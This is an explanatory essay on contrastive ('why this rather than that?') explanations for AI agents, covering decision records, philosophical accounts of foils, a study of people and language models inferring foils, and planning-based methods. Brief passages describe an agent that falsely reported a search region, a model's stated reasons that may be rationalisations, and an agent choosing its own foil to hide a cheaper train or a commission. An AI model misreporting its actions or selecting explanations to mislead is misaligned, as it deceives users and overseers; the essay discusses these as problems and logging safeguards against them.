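*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026), by two engineers at Oracle, proposes a record with more room for reasons, the Agent Execution Record. At each step, the agent notes what it wanted to find out, what it concluded and how that changed its plan. Its final verdict lists each hypothesis it rejected, the reason and the step that ruled it out. In the paper's running example, an agent investigates failed connections to a database and concludes that one machine ran out of memory. It rejected a break in the network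 because "all nodes" were "reachable", and it cites its first step as the evidence. But that step only looked up the machines' addresses, which doesn't involve contacting the machines. The agent may well have been right to rule out the network, but the cited step doesn't support that. Someone who asked only "Why do you blame the memory?" would probably have missed this weakness, because the answer wouldn't mention the network.

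*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends recording when an agent made each decision and what the decision depends on, so that the agent can revise it in response to new information while there is still time. If the train program had recorded that its choice depended on a 60-euro fare, a drop to 45 euros could prompt it to compare the trains again before the ticket became non-refundable. This works only for dependencies that the agent recorded when it decided.

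### What an incomplete log loses

Suppose the program stores only the ticket it bought. Two days later the user asks why it didn't choose the slower train with a change. The program looks up the fare, which has risen to 75 euros, and answers that this train would cost 175 euros in total. That is correct at the new fare, but when the program made its choice, the fare was 60 euros and the total was 160. The program also can't tell her whether it rejected the 55-euro train or never found it, because it kept no list of the trains it found.

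*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and finds that logs usually record operations in detail, such as inputs, outputs and timings, but record the agent's reasoning less consistently. Software can observe a tool call directly, but it can log a reason only if the agent states one. When the reason is missing, anyone analysing the log later can only infer one.

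Vispute and Kadam show why such an inference can fail. In one run, their agent checks a database component because its plan is to check every layer of the system in order. In another, it checks the same component because a code in the error message pointed there. The actions and results are identical, so a log of them doesn't show whether the check was routine or a response to a clue. The text the model wrote along the way might contain the reason, but it might also omit it or contain a rationalisation instead. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that even when the text contains the reasoning, someone must pick out the alternatives and the criterion before judging the choice.

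Expectations can be just as hard to recover. If the train program stored only a total of 150 euros, nobody could tell whether it expected a three-hour journey for 90 euros or a four-hour journey for 70. Yau and colleagues prove a similar result for programs that learn by trial and error and keep only an estimate of the total reward each action will bring. In their example, two opening moves lead to different places but the same final reward, so the estimates are equal and can't be used to tell which course the program expected to follow. They solve this by keeping a second table during training, which tracks the situations the program expects to reach and is updated whenever the estimates change. In simple problems, this table is guaranteed to agree with the estimates. The guarantee doesn't hold when neural networks replace the tables, but the method still gave useful results in their experiments.

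Recording reasons when the choice is made doesn't guarantee that they are true. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that their agent fills in its own record, and a language model can write down a reason that played no part in its choice. As a partial check, they place software between the agent and its tools to keep a separate log that the agent can't alter. They describe an agent that reported searching in the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn. The log can expose a false report of an action and show whether an agent that claims to have ruled out a cause ran any relevant test, but it can't show what produced the choice.

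### What counts as an alternative considered?

A program that compares two trains can easily store both. But a trip with five bookings and 20 options for each has 3.2 million combinations. At one kilobyte each, a full list would take 3.2 gigabytes, and no user would read it. By comparison, Vispute and Kadam estimate that a ten-step investigation with a few hypotheses takes 25 to 130 kilobytes.

A search program also does not necessarily examine every combination. If the first train arrives after the user's meeting, the program can discard all 160,000 combinations that begin with that train without examining them. Whether it "considered" them depends on how the word is defined.

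*Pollard* (2026) defines alternatives very narrowly. It describes software that checks an agent's actions against rules and resource limits before they run, and stores each attempt it refuses. The paper counts these refusals as alternatives considered but not executed. By that definition, the train program never considered the train with a change, because it never tried to buy that ticket. Pollard also deliberately leaves out the justification for a choice.

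Decision2Care, an experimental agent for emergency medicine, allows a more useful definition, in which an option counts as considered if the agent gave it a probability. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, built it so that a model scores every option on a list and fixed rules turn the scores into actions. They tested it on the records of 546 past hospital admissions. One patient had abdominal pain shortly after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the model gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder, and gave a blood clot in the lungs 0.05. The clot's probability rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can see that the clot, which was the correct diagnosis, was on the list from the start, and which result brought it to the top.

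These disease probabilities come from a separate question that doesn't affect which test the agent orders next, so they are still not quite a record of what drove its choices. To find out what a diagnosis depended on, Bao and colleagues removed evidence and ran the diagnosis again, which is practical because a case takes about two seconds. Four of the agent's 269 most confident diagnoses were wrong, and the researchers traced each to a single imaging report. Without that report, the agent reached the correct diagnosis in three of the four cases.

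This precision comes with lower accuracy. Decision2Care diagnosed 86.5% of cases correctly, while the best of the agents that reason in text reached 91.7%. It can also score only the options on its list, so a disease that its designers left out can appear only as "other", much as the third train could not appear in the train program's comparison.

For the five-part trip, a program could store the ten best itineraries with their totals and expected arrival times. For the rest, it could store each rule it used to discard a group and how many itineraries the rule discarded. If a user then asked about a particular itinerary, the program could answer that it ranked the itinerary fourth, that it discarded the itinerary without examining it individually because the first train arrives too late, or that it never found the itinerary. It could also calculate a total for an itinerary the user names,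 but it should present this as a new calculation.

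## Why does "why this?" usually mean "why this rather than that?"

An agent with a good decision record could list dozens of reasons for a single booking, but a user who asks "Why this train?" seldom wants them all. The reasons she wants depend on what she is comparing the train with. When a reporter asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "Because that's where the money is." Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, use the story to show how someone can answer a different question from the one asked. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the reporter wanted to know why he robbed them rather than leaving them alone.

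The philosopher Alan Garfinkel told the same story in 1981 to argue that people only ever explain an event relative to a range of alternatives. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) traces the idea through Garfinkel and several others, including Bas van Fraassen. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen described a why-question as having a topic, the thing to explain, and a contrast class, the topic together with its alternatives. The asker assumes that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and the answer must give a true and relevant reason. In the terms of the train example, the topic is the fact and each alternative is a foil. The contrast class for "Why the direct train?" might be two trains, every way to reach the city, or just booking and not booking.

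### The difference condition

Peter Lipton proposed a test of relevance in his 1990 article "Contrastive Explanation". As Miller quotes it, anyone explaining why P rather than Q must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q". This difference consists of a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the ...". The history of not-Q is whatever actually led to Q not happening.

Suppose the train program can also book flights, and finds one that costs 150 euros and takes two hours.

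| | Direct train | Train with a change | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on Friday | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a free seat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Journey | 3 hours | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Fare | 90 euros | 60 euros | 150 euros |
| Fare plus 20 euros per hour | 150 euros | 160 euros | 190 euros |

The free seat is a cause of the booking, since the program would not have booked a full train. But it doesn't explain why the program preferred the direct train to the two alternatives, because they had free seats too. All three also run on Friday, so that doesn't explain the preference either. The three-hour journey explains why the program didn't choose the train with a change, but not why it didn't choose the flight, which is faster. The program chose the train over the flight because the fare is 60 euros lower, which outweighs the extra hour of travel, valued at 20 euros.

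David Lewis had suggested a slightly different test, that the explanation should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. He once visited Monash University in Melbourne rather than Oxford, and explained that Monash had invited him. Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that the Monash invitation would no longer explain Lewis's choice if Oxford had invited him too. It would still pass Lewis's test, though, because it could not have caused a trip to Oxford. Under Lewis's test, the program could also say that it chose the direct train because that train had a free seat. Lipton's condition rules this out because the other train had one too.

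Lipton acknowledges that his condition is incomplete. It is easiest to apply when there are two actual cases to compare, as when an agent chooses between two existing trains. But he doesn't define "corresponding", and he doesn't settle what to say when several differences point in opposite directions. Many of an agent's choices involve such trade-offs. "It was two hours quicker" satisfies the condition but omits that the direct train cost 30 euros more, and the user needs both figures to judge the choice.

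### Why people leave out shared causes

The psychologist Denis Hilton reached a similar view in 1990 by treating explanation as a form of conversation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) quotes his claim that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". The paper connects his account with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation: be truthful, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. An agent that mentions the free seat breaks the rules on quantity and relevance.

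Cheng and Novick (1991) observe that air-accident investigators don't give gravity as the cause of a crash, although the plane would not have fallen without it. They compare the conversational account with two others, one in which people pick out whatever is abnormal and one in which they pick out whatever varies with the effect. All three accounts can explain why nobody mentions gravity, which also acts on planes that land safely.

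Hilton's account and Lipton's condition can still lead an agent to give different explanations. On Hilton's account, the program should leave out what the user already knows, even if it is a difference between the trains. If she knows the direct train is quicker, she learns more from hearing how much the program thinks her time is worth. Under Lipton's condition, the program should leave out what the trains share, even if she doesn't know it. If both trains leave from a station on the far side of town, the program wouldn't mention it, though she would probably like to know.

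Lipton adds that naming a foil makes a vague question precise. "Why the direct train?" is partly a question about what would have been different if the program had not booked it. The train might have been full, her calendar might have shown a meeting, or the payment might have failed. Adding "rather than the one with a change" narrows the possibilities by holding fixed everything the two trains have in common. The user doesn't need to know what they have in common, so she can ask a precise question about a search she never saw.

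A foil also helps find faults. Lipton imagines receiving a complete explanation of why his car is belching black smoke. Many of the causes would also be needed for the car to run normally, so removing one might stop the engine. He would do better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, a complete explanation of a bad booking would include the website search and the calendar check, which the program also needs for good bookings. If the user asks why it didn't book the cheaper train, she is more likely to learn which part needs correcting.

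### Comparing options, people and dates

A foil need not be another option in the same choice. In 2002 the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber distinguished contrasts between properties, between objects and between times. For the train program, these might be:

- **Properties:** "Why did you book me the direct train rather than the one with a change?" The direct train saves two hours, worth 40 euros, for an extra 30.
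- **Objects:** "Why did you book me the direct train, but my colleague the slower one?" The colleague told the program that an hour was worth only 10 euros, which puts the slower train 10 euros ahead.
- **Times:** "Why the direct train this Friday, but the slower one last Friday?" Last Friday the direct train cost 110 euros, which put it 10 euros behind.

In the questions about the colleague and about last Friday, both bookings really happened. Miller calls such questions bi-factual and writes that he knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed them. He does cite a study in which doctors using a diagnostic system wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses. An agent with good records could answer bi-factual questions by comparing the records of the two bookings. If its maker had changed the program in between, the bookings might differ because of that change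 rather than because of the trains, and Miller's definitions allow an answer to cite a changed rule.

### A formal definition for AI

Miller did much to bring this work into AI. His earlier review covered more than 250 publications on explanation, and he put contrast first among four findings that he thought most AI researchers had missed. He complained that most programs that addressed "why not?" questions didn't look for the difference between fact and foil. If a program explains the fact and the foil separately and in full, the user has to find the difference herself.

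His 2021 paper turns the difference condition into a definition that a program could apply. It uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that determine their values from one another. The definition builds on the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's account of an actual cause. Roughly, X = x is an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold. First, X had the value x and the event happened. Second, the event would not have happened if X had taken some other value while certain other variables kept their actual values. Third, X includes no unnecessary variables. A partial cause is any part of an actual cause.

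Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, that meets five conditions:

1. X = x is a partial cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not happen.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, X = y is a partial cause of the foil.
4. Every variable in X has a different value in x and in y.
5. X is as large as it can be while meeting the other conditions.

In Miller's example, a program identifies small creatures in pictures. A bee has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly has the same features, except that it has no stinger and only two wings. All five of the bee's features are causes of the label "bee". If someone asks why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly", condition 4 excludes the legs and eyes, which the fly shares. The two remaining contrastive causes are that the bee has a stinger and the fly has none, and that the bee has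 four wings rather than two. Miller also requires a contrastive explanation to tell the listener something she was unsure of and to contain nothing superfluous.

The third condition requires the foil to be possible in the model. If it isn't, there is no difference to cite, and Miller says the answer should be that the foil is impossible. That answer would be wrong for the 55-euro train, which exists but is missing from the program's model.

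McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, show that Miller's definition inherits problems from an early definition of explanation by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which Halpern later revised. Suppose that either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, and that the listener considers every combination of events possible, including no fire. The early definition yields no explanation of the fire, whereas the revised one gives the lightning or the match, as most people would. In another case, the early definition adds irrelevant details, such as that nobody dropped a match, when lightning alone was enough. McAreavey and Liu keep Miller's treatment of contrast but replace the early definition of explanation with two newer ones.

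When each option has its own features, the five conditions can also accept a feature that the options share. If the direct train had been full, the program would have booked the train with a change. The pair "free seat, no free seat" therefore meets all five conditions, even though both trains had free seats. Lewis's test has the same weakness. It doesn't show in the bee example because "bee" and "fly" are two labels for a single picture with one set of features. To get the answer Lipton wanted, the program's designer would have to add a step that compares the trains feature by feature and drops whatever they share.

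### How contrastive and counterfactual explanations differ

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse because both involve something that didn't happen. In Miller's account, a foil replaces the outcome, such as the booking, while a counterfactual replaces a cause, such as the fare.

Miller proves that, on his definitions, when there are only two possible outcomes, an ordinary cause of the fact is also a contrastive cause, and vice versa. Suppose the program must book one of the two trains. Anything that would have stopped it booking the direct train would have made it book the other, so "What would have changed your choice?" and "What would have made you choose the other train?" have the same answers.

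A counterfactual explanation answers a "rather than" question only if it leads to the alternative the user asked about. With the flight as a third option, "I would have chosen differently if the direct train had cost more than 100 euros" is still a true counterfactual explanation. But the program would then have booked the train with a change, so the explanation doesn't help a user who asked about the flight. The program would have booked the flight only if the fare had been below 110 euros or if the program had valued an hour at more than 60 euros.

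The two approaches give different answers even when they pick out the same causes. "It saves two hours for 30 euros more" gives the difference between the trains, while "I would have booked the other one if it had cost less than 50 euros" gives a threshold. The threshold is useful to someone who wants a different result next time, but it leaves out the two hours. Miller found that most programs built to answer "why not?" gave counterfactual answers.

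A program can also use a counterfactual to find a contrast. Merhout and Inclezan built an agent that schedules hospital nurses and incurs penalties for breaking rules. To explain an action, their system checks whether leaving it out would have had undesirable results. For example, if a night shift that needs three nurses would have had only one, the agent would have incurred a seven-point penalty, so the system could give understaffing as the reason. This explains why the agent assigned a nurse rather than not assigning her. Explaining to a manager why it picked her rather than a colleague requires a comparison with a schedule that has the colleague on that shift.

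### Is there always a "rather than"?

In 1988 the philosopher Dennis Temple argued that the contrastive question "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", and so is an ordinary question about a slightly longer fact. If he is right, the program only has to explain why it booked the direct train and why it didn't book the other.

Lipton replies that this asks for too much. Explaining "P and not Q" requires explaining both parts, whereas explaining "P rather than Q" requires only a difference between P and Q. In Miller's bee example, someone who knows only that the creature has four wings can't fully explain the label "bee", but can explain why it isn't "fly". Lipton also argues against a related view, on which one explains P and then points out that P ruled out Q. This fails when P and Q could both have happened. If Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones doesn't,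 Smith's illness didn't protect Jones. The view also can't explain why a good answer about one foil may be a bad answer about another, as with the three-hour journey and the flight.

Other philosophers have since defended versions of Temple's position, but an agent's designer doesn't have to settle the argument. Even if the two questions are logically equivalent, learning how one train differs from the other helps a user who asks about it more than a full account of each.

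The objection that some why-questions have no foil matters more in practice. Van Bouwel and Weber held that people ask plain questions because they are curious how something came about, and that the answer should trace an unbroken chain of causes. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, also distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones, and takes explaining an event to mean giving some information about its causal history, with or without a foil. An investigator who asks why an agent paid the same bill twice may want every step from the request to the second payment. The question could be rephrased as "Why did it pay twice rather than not?", but Miller reports that Lipton himself concluded that such a question amounts to asking for all the causes.

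It is hard to measure how often people have a foil in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg cite an experiment in which people explained why an item belonged to a category and implicitly compared it with another category. But most of the why-questions in the household-robot study stated no contrast, and they may have had unstated foils or none. "Usually" is therefore a safer claim than Hilton's "every", and it is best supported for surprising choices, where the foil is likely to be what the user expected. If the user doesn't say what she expected, the agent has to ask or guess, and a wrong guess can produce a true but useless answer. Miller gives the example of someone asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving it shut, but not if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would also be a reason to do that.

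### When the omissions mislead

A contrastive answer leaves out whatever the chosen option and the alternative have in common, so it won't reveal a mistake that affects both. Suppose the user asked for a train on Saturday and the program misread this as Friday. It may compare two Friday trains correctly and give a correct answer to "Why not the one with a change?" without mentioning the day. The program should therefore state how it understood the request before comparing the options.

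An explanation can also easily omit the standard the program used to compare its options. The program valued an hour at 20 euros for both trains, so a strict reading of Lipton's condition would exclude this figure. Miller's definition includes it, because the program would have booked the slower train if it had valued an hour at 10 euros. Miller's definition is the better guide for an agent here, since the figure may be what the user wants to correct.

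Shared causes can also hide a conflict of interest. If the program lists only trains from companies that pay its maker a commission, the commission determines which trains are listed but doesn't explain why the program chose one of them over another. Even an honest comparison of the listed trains would therefore leave out the commission.

Whoever chooses the foil can take advantage of this. In one of Lipton's examples, India suffers a famine after a drought, and the government has not stored enough food. The drought explains why the famine happened that year rather than in other years, when there were no reserves either. The lack of reserves explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries that had a drought. A minister who wants to avoid discussing the reserves can compare this year with last year and truthfully blame the drought. An agent that picks its own foil could similarly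 compare the direct train with the 150-euro flight and never mention the 60-euro train.

The user can recover some of what an answer leaves out by asking for a comparison with an alternative that differs on the missing point. Asking "Why Friday rather than Saturday?" exposes the misread date, and an honest answer to "Why these companies rather than others?" should mention the commission. But she will only think to ask these questions if she already suspects the day or the list.

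## How can an agent tell which alternative the user has in mind?

Willie Sutton's reply about the money explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the reporter wanted to know why he robbed banks at all. In his 1976 autobiography, *Where the Money Was*, Sutton denied ever saying the line and credited it to a reporter who needed to fill out a story. He wrote that he robbed banks because he enjoyed it, which does answer the question of why he did it at all.

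People who hear the story usually notice the mismatch, although nobody in it states a foil. Miller reports that most researchers in this area think people are good at inferring foils. An agent asked only "Why the direct train?" has to make the same inference. Philosophers have listed the kinds of contrast a foil could involve, such as those between properties, objects and times, but these lists don't explain how a listener settles on one foil. Besch and Gerstenberg ran an experiment to find out.

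### How people infer the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg wrote 15 vignettes, with three variations on each of five short scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window. The variations change who wants cooler air, whether the air conditioning would work better than the window, and whether it is hotter inside or outside. The alternatives are the same in all three variations: Frank opens the window, Sally leaves it shut, or Sally turns on the air conditioning.

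The researchers recruited 200 people online and divided them into four groups. Everyone read all 15 vignettes, but each group answered a different question about them.

| Group size | Question | Knew what happened? | Correlation with choice of foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | What did the questioner mean? | Yes | (this is the choice of foil) |
| 52 | What do you think could have happened instead? | Yes | 0.82 |
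| 48 | What do you think is closest to what happened? | Yes | 0.62 |
| 49 | What do you think could happen next? | No | 0.58 |

The first group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and picked one of three fuller versions, such as "Why did Sally instead of Frank open the window?" For each of the 45 alternatives, the researchers compared the share of this group that chose it with the share in each of the other groups. A correlation of 1 would mean the two shares rose and fell exactly together.

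People's judgments about what could have happened instead were the best guide to the foil, the alternative someone has in mind. These judgments accounted for 67% of the variation in the first group's choices, and adding the other two groups' answers raised this only to 72%.

The question about closeness roughly tests an older idea. Lipton held that a contrastive question makes sense only if the fact and the foil have largely similar histories, and Miller inferred from this that a listener could use the similarity to work out the foil. Closeness correlated with the choice of foil, but it added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for what could have happened instead.

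Part of the main result follows from the wording. A foil is more or less by definition something that could have happened instead, so two of the groups were answering similar questions. The poor performance of forecasts is more informative. In a second analysis, based on individual choices, predicting the foil from what people thought could happen next was less accurate than giving each alternative an equal chance.

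### Why the outcome changes the likely foil

In one variation, only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning would work better than the window, and it is hotter outside than inside. A reader might at first expect Sally to leave the window shut or turn on the air conditioning. When she opens the window instead, the reader can infer that she is hot too or wants to do Frank a favour. Either would give her a reason to cool the room, so her choice of the window is now more puzzling than the fact that she acted. "Why did Sally open the window?" therefore probably means "rather than turn on the air conditioning". Besch and Gerstenberg offer this as a likely explanation of their result but did not test it separately.

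The same thing can happen with a train booking. Before the program books anything, the user may mainly doubt whether Friday's trains have seats left, so she half expects no booking at all. Once she sees a 90-euro ticket, she knows there were seats, and "Why the direct train?" is more likely to be about the price. A program that relied on her earlier expectations would explain why it booked a train rather than nothing. It would do better to start from what she can see when she asks.

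### How language models did on the same task

Besch and Gerstenberg put the same vignettes and questions to four language models. Each model answered each question 50 times per vignette, giving only the letter of its choice, with no memory of its other answers. The table shows how often a model's most frequent choice of foil matched people's most frequent choice. It also shows how much of the variation in foil choices was explained by the answers to "What do you think could have happened instead?"

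| | Vignettes matching people's choice of foil | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (Meta) | 12 of 15 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 10 of 15 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral AI) | 6 of 15 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 5 of 15 | 3% |
| People | | 67% |

Random guessing would match people on about five vignettes, so the two small models did little or no better than chance. Llama and GPT-5.2 differ by only two vignettes, which is too few to rank them.

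The link between expectations and foils was also weaker in the models than in people. In the second analysis, no model's expectations predicted its own foils better than treating all foils as equally likely. A model could therefore pick the same foil as people even if that foil didn't match the alternative it had given as likely. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that the models produce probable sequences of words that happen to overlap with human choices. Their data don't establish this, because the models answered with a single letter, which doesn't show how they reached it. They propose a future study in which models reason in writing.

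The models were also overconfident in their choices. Besch and Gerstenberg measured this with cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives little probability to alternatives that many people chose. Giving each alternative a one-in-three chance would score 1.10. The four models scored between 1.65 and 2.63, while using one half of the human participants to predict the other half scored 0.86. Such overconfidence would be a problem in an agent because it would leave the agent no reason to ask the user about the foil.

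All of this evidence comes from stories a few sentences long, with three alternatives supplied. The four models have since been superseded, and newer ones that reason before answering may do better. In speech, stress can reveal which alternative the user has in mind. "Why did *Sally* open the window?" probably means "Why Sally rather than Frank?"

Two other features of the study limit what it can show about agents. The vignettes had no real questioner, so the results measure agreement about what someone probably meant, not whether anyone guessed correctly. The researchers also told participants to assume that the questioner knew the same facts as they did, which is rarely true of an agent and its user. The train program has found fares that the user hasn't seen, and she knows about a 55-euro train that was missing from its results.

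### Five ways to settle the foil

Unlike these participants, a system doesn't have to guess. Suppose the user normally flies to this city and is surprised not to be flying on Friday, but asks only "Why the direct train?" The program calculates that the direct train costs 150 euros in fare and time, the train with a change 160 and the flight 190.

| Method | Alternative the answer would address |
|---|---|
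| Ask the user | The flight |
| Have her choose before she sees the program's choice | The flight, if that is what she picks |
| Predict her choice from other customers' choices | The train with a change, if most of them pick the lowest fare |
| Take the program's runner-up | The train with a change |
| Cover every alternative | Both |

Winikoff recommends **asking the user**, and Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may need to state the foil when they put why-questions to a chatbot. This takes an extra exchange, and the user has to be able to put her expectation into words. Her answer may still be vague. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) point out in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* that a foil can be partial. In "Why isn't this action in the plan?", the foil is every plan that contains the action. "Why not a flight?" likewise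 covers every flight that day. A foil can also be a whole course of action. In an example from *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), a user asks why an agent moved up and then right instead of going right until it hit a wall and then up.

Asking can also prompt the user to name a foil she didn't have in mind. If she was only curious how the booking came about, she may make one up to be helpful. If the program offers her a choice between the slower train and the flight, she may pick one and forget the train on the poster.

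**Having the user choose first** shows what she would have done, so the agent doesn't have to guess. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried this with people who were picking exercises for fictional characters with an AI's advice. Those who had to choose first felt less competent, less free in their decisions and less connected to the AI than those who saw a comparison straight away. The drawback is greater for an agent, because a user who has to compare the trains herself has delegated very little.

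Her first choice may also be the wrong foil. She might pick the direct train herself before seeing any fares, and then be surprised by the price. Her choice would then match the program's, so there would be nothing to contrast, even though she still has a question about the cheaper train. The window experiment points to the same risk, because people's prior expectations were the weakest predictor of the foil.

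**Predicting the likely human choice** spares the user that work, but it requires data on past choices, and a wrong prediction leads the agent to correct a mistake the user didn't make. Buçinca and colleagues trained a model on the unaided choices of earlier participants and presented its prediction as what "many people" would choose. They suggest fitting a model to each user, because those choices varied widely and a model of the average person will often be wrong about an individual. The train program could predict that this customer would fly if its records showed that she flew on her last ten trips. In medicine, Buçinca and colleagues suggest, the foil could be the treatment that clinical guidelines recommend.

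**Taking the runner-up** as the alternative requires the least work, because an agent that ranks its options has already identified the second-best. Yau and colleagues contrast an agent's best action with its second-best. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, do the same for a simulated car on a motorway. They assume that the second-best action is the most relevant alternative and leave alternatives chosen by the user for future work.

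The assumption fails for the user who normally flies. The program's runner-up is the train with a change, so it tells her that the direct train saves two hours for 30 euros more. This is correct, but she was never considering the slower train and still doesn't know why she isn't flying. The program ranked the options by its own values, which don't account for her habit of flying. Winikoff suspects a similar mismatch in his study, where a robot explained why it flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than throwing it.

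The runner-up can also be too similar to the choice, or too poor, to be a useful comparison. When a trip has millions of possible itineraries, the runner-up may be the chosen itinerary with a slightly later airport bus. In one of Yau and colleagues' examples, the second-best action would have left a simulated taxi where it was. The runner-up is more useful for showing how close the decision was. The train with a change lost by only 10 euros, which a user may want to know whatever she had expected.

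**Covering every alternative** removes the need to guess. Chakraborti and colleagues interpret a bare "Why this plan?" as "as opposed to all other plans", and when the user names no foil, Winikoff's agent gives every reason that would answer any valid one. This makes the answer longer, which works against the main advantage of a contrastive explanation. With two alternatives the answer is still short, but with hundreds it approaches a full explanation. It also covers only the alternatives included in the program, so it still omits the 55-euro train.

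An agent that merges its reasons carelessly can give a false answer. For example, a direct train may be quicker than the train with a change and cheaper than the flight. If the agent shortens this to "It was quicker and cheaper", the user will probably conclude that the direct train was the quickest and cheapest option, when it was neither. The agent must say which alternative each reason rules out.

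An agent doesn't always need to know the exact foil. If all the likely alternatives are slower and the agent chose on speed, "It was the quickest" answers the question for any of them. The agent needs to find out more only when the likely foils need different answers, as the slower train and the flight do. Even then it can often guess, as long as the user can see what it guessed. The program could say that it chose the direct train over the one with a change because it saves two hours for 30 euros more, and over the flight because flying would save only one more hour for another 60 euros. If she had something else in mind, she can see that the answer doesn't cover it and ask again. If the program said only "It was quicker", she couldn't see which alternative it had guessed, and if she was thinking of the flight, she could believe that the train is faster than the plane.

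## How does an agent that plans answer "why not?"

Once a planning agent knows which alternative the user has in mind, it can work out an answer from its model of the task. The model lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with what each action requires, changes and costs. If the user asks why she isn't on the slower train, which involves a change, the agent could report the preference that decided the choice. It could also plan the trip again using the slower train and compare the totals, or look for a mistaken belief that makes the slower train seem better to her. Researchers have built a method around each of these ideas.

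### Reading the answer off a goal-plan tree

Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent doesn't work out its plans from scratch. Its programmers wrote down the possible ways to reach its goals in advance, as a *goal-plan tree*. Actions sit at the bottom of the tree and goals above them. For some goals the agent must do everything on the branches below, and for others it chooses one branch. A branch may have a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it. In simplified form, the coffee tree looks like this:

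- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do all in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Get its own card, if it has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if one is available
    - Walk to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office (walk there, get a pod, get the coffee)
  - Shop coffee, if it has money (walk there, pay, get the coffee)

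The method collects three kinds of reason for an action:

- *Desires* are the goals above the action in the tree. The method skips goals that only offer a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
- *Beliefs* are conditions that the agent took to be true or false. Some made the action possible, and others ruled out a different branch.
- *Valuings* are preferences between branches that were all open to the agent.

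In the example, the agent has money and could borrow a colleague's card, but Ann is out. It gets its own card, walks to the kitchen and gets the coffee. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons. If the user adds "instead of a colleague's card", the method removes four of them.

| Reason | Kind | Does it stay in the shorter answer? |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No, because either card serves this goal |
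| A staff card was available | Belief | No, because this is a condition for kitchen coffee, whichever card the agent uses |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No, because this affected where to get coffee, not which card to use |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No, for the same reason |
| It had its own card | Belief | Yes |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |

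To decide what to remove, the method finds the lowest goal that the two actions share, which here is getting a staff card. It drops the desires and conditions attached to that goal or to anything above it, because they apply equally to both cards. It also drops every choice the agent made higher in the tree. Another filter removes the conditions that made earlier steps possible, on the assumption that someone who asks about the third step of a plan does not object to the first two. This filter changes nothing here because getting the card was the first step.

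The filters can remove the reason a user needs. In another of Winikoff's examples, a rescue drone has agreed to guide a first responder, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station. If a user asks why it flew there instead of charging, the answer is that it was not yet at the station. The filters omit the low battery because it is equally a reason to charge. A user who expected the drone to guide the responder would need to hear about the battery.

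If the user doesn't name a foil, the agent combines its answers for all the valid ones. A foil is valid if it and the action in question are on different branches of some choice and each could have been the first step on its branch. For "Why did you get your own card?", the valid foils include setting off for the shop. All six reasons help explain why the agent didn't set off for the shop, so the combined answer contains all six and the user gains nothing from the method.

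To measure how much shorter an answer gets when the foil is known, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes and no more than five levels. For every action and every valid foil, he counted the reasons in the full and the contrastive answers. Once the full answer had more than ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly the same. This makes sense because a bigger tree adds many reasons that the fact and the foil share. The conditions in these trees were arbitrary labels, so the test measured only length. Winikoff examined in a separate study whether people prefer the shorter answers.

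The agent also uses the tree to make its choices, so reasons taken from it are more likely to be faithful than reasons from a separate component trained to sound convincing. But a valuing shows only which branch the agent prefers. A train program built this way could answer that it prefers the direct train, but it could add that this train saves two hours and costs 30 euros more only if its programmers had included those details. The tree also contains only the alternatives that the programmers thought of.

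### Forcing the alternative and planning again

A planner that searches for its plans may never have examined the user's alternative. Fox and colleagues therefore propose constructing that alternative when she asks about it. The program follows the original plan up to the point where she would have acted differently, inserts her action, and plans again from the resulting situation. It can then compare the two plans on the measure the planner minimizes.

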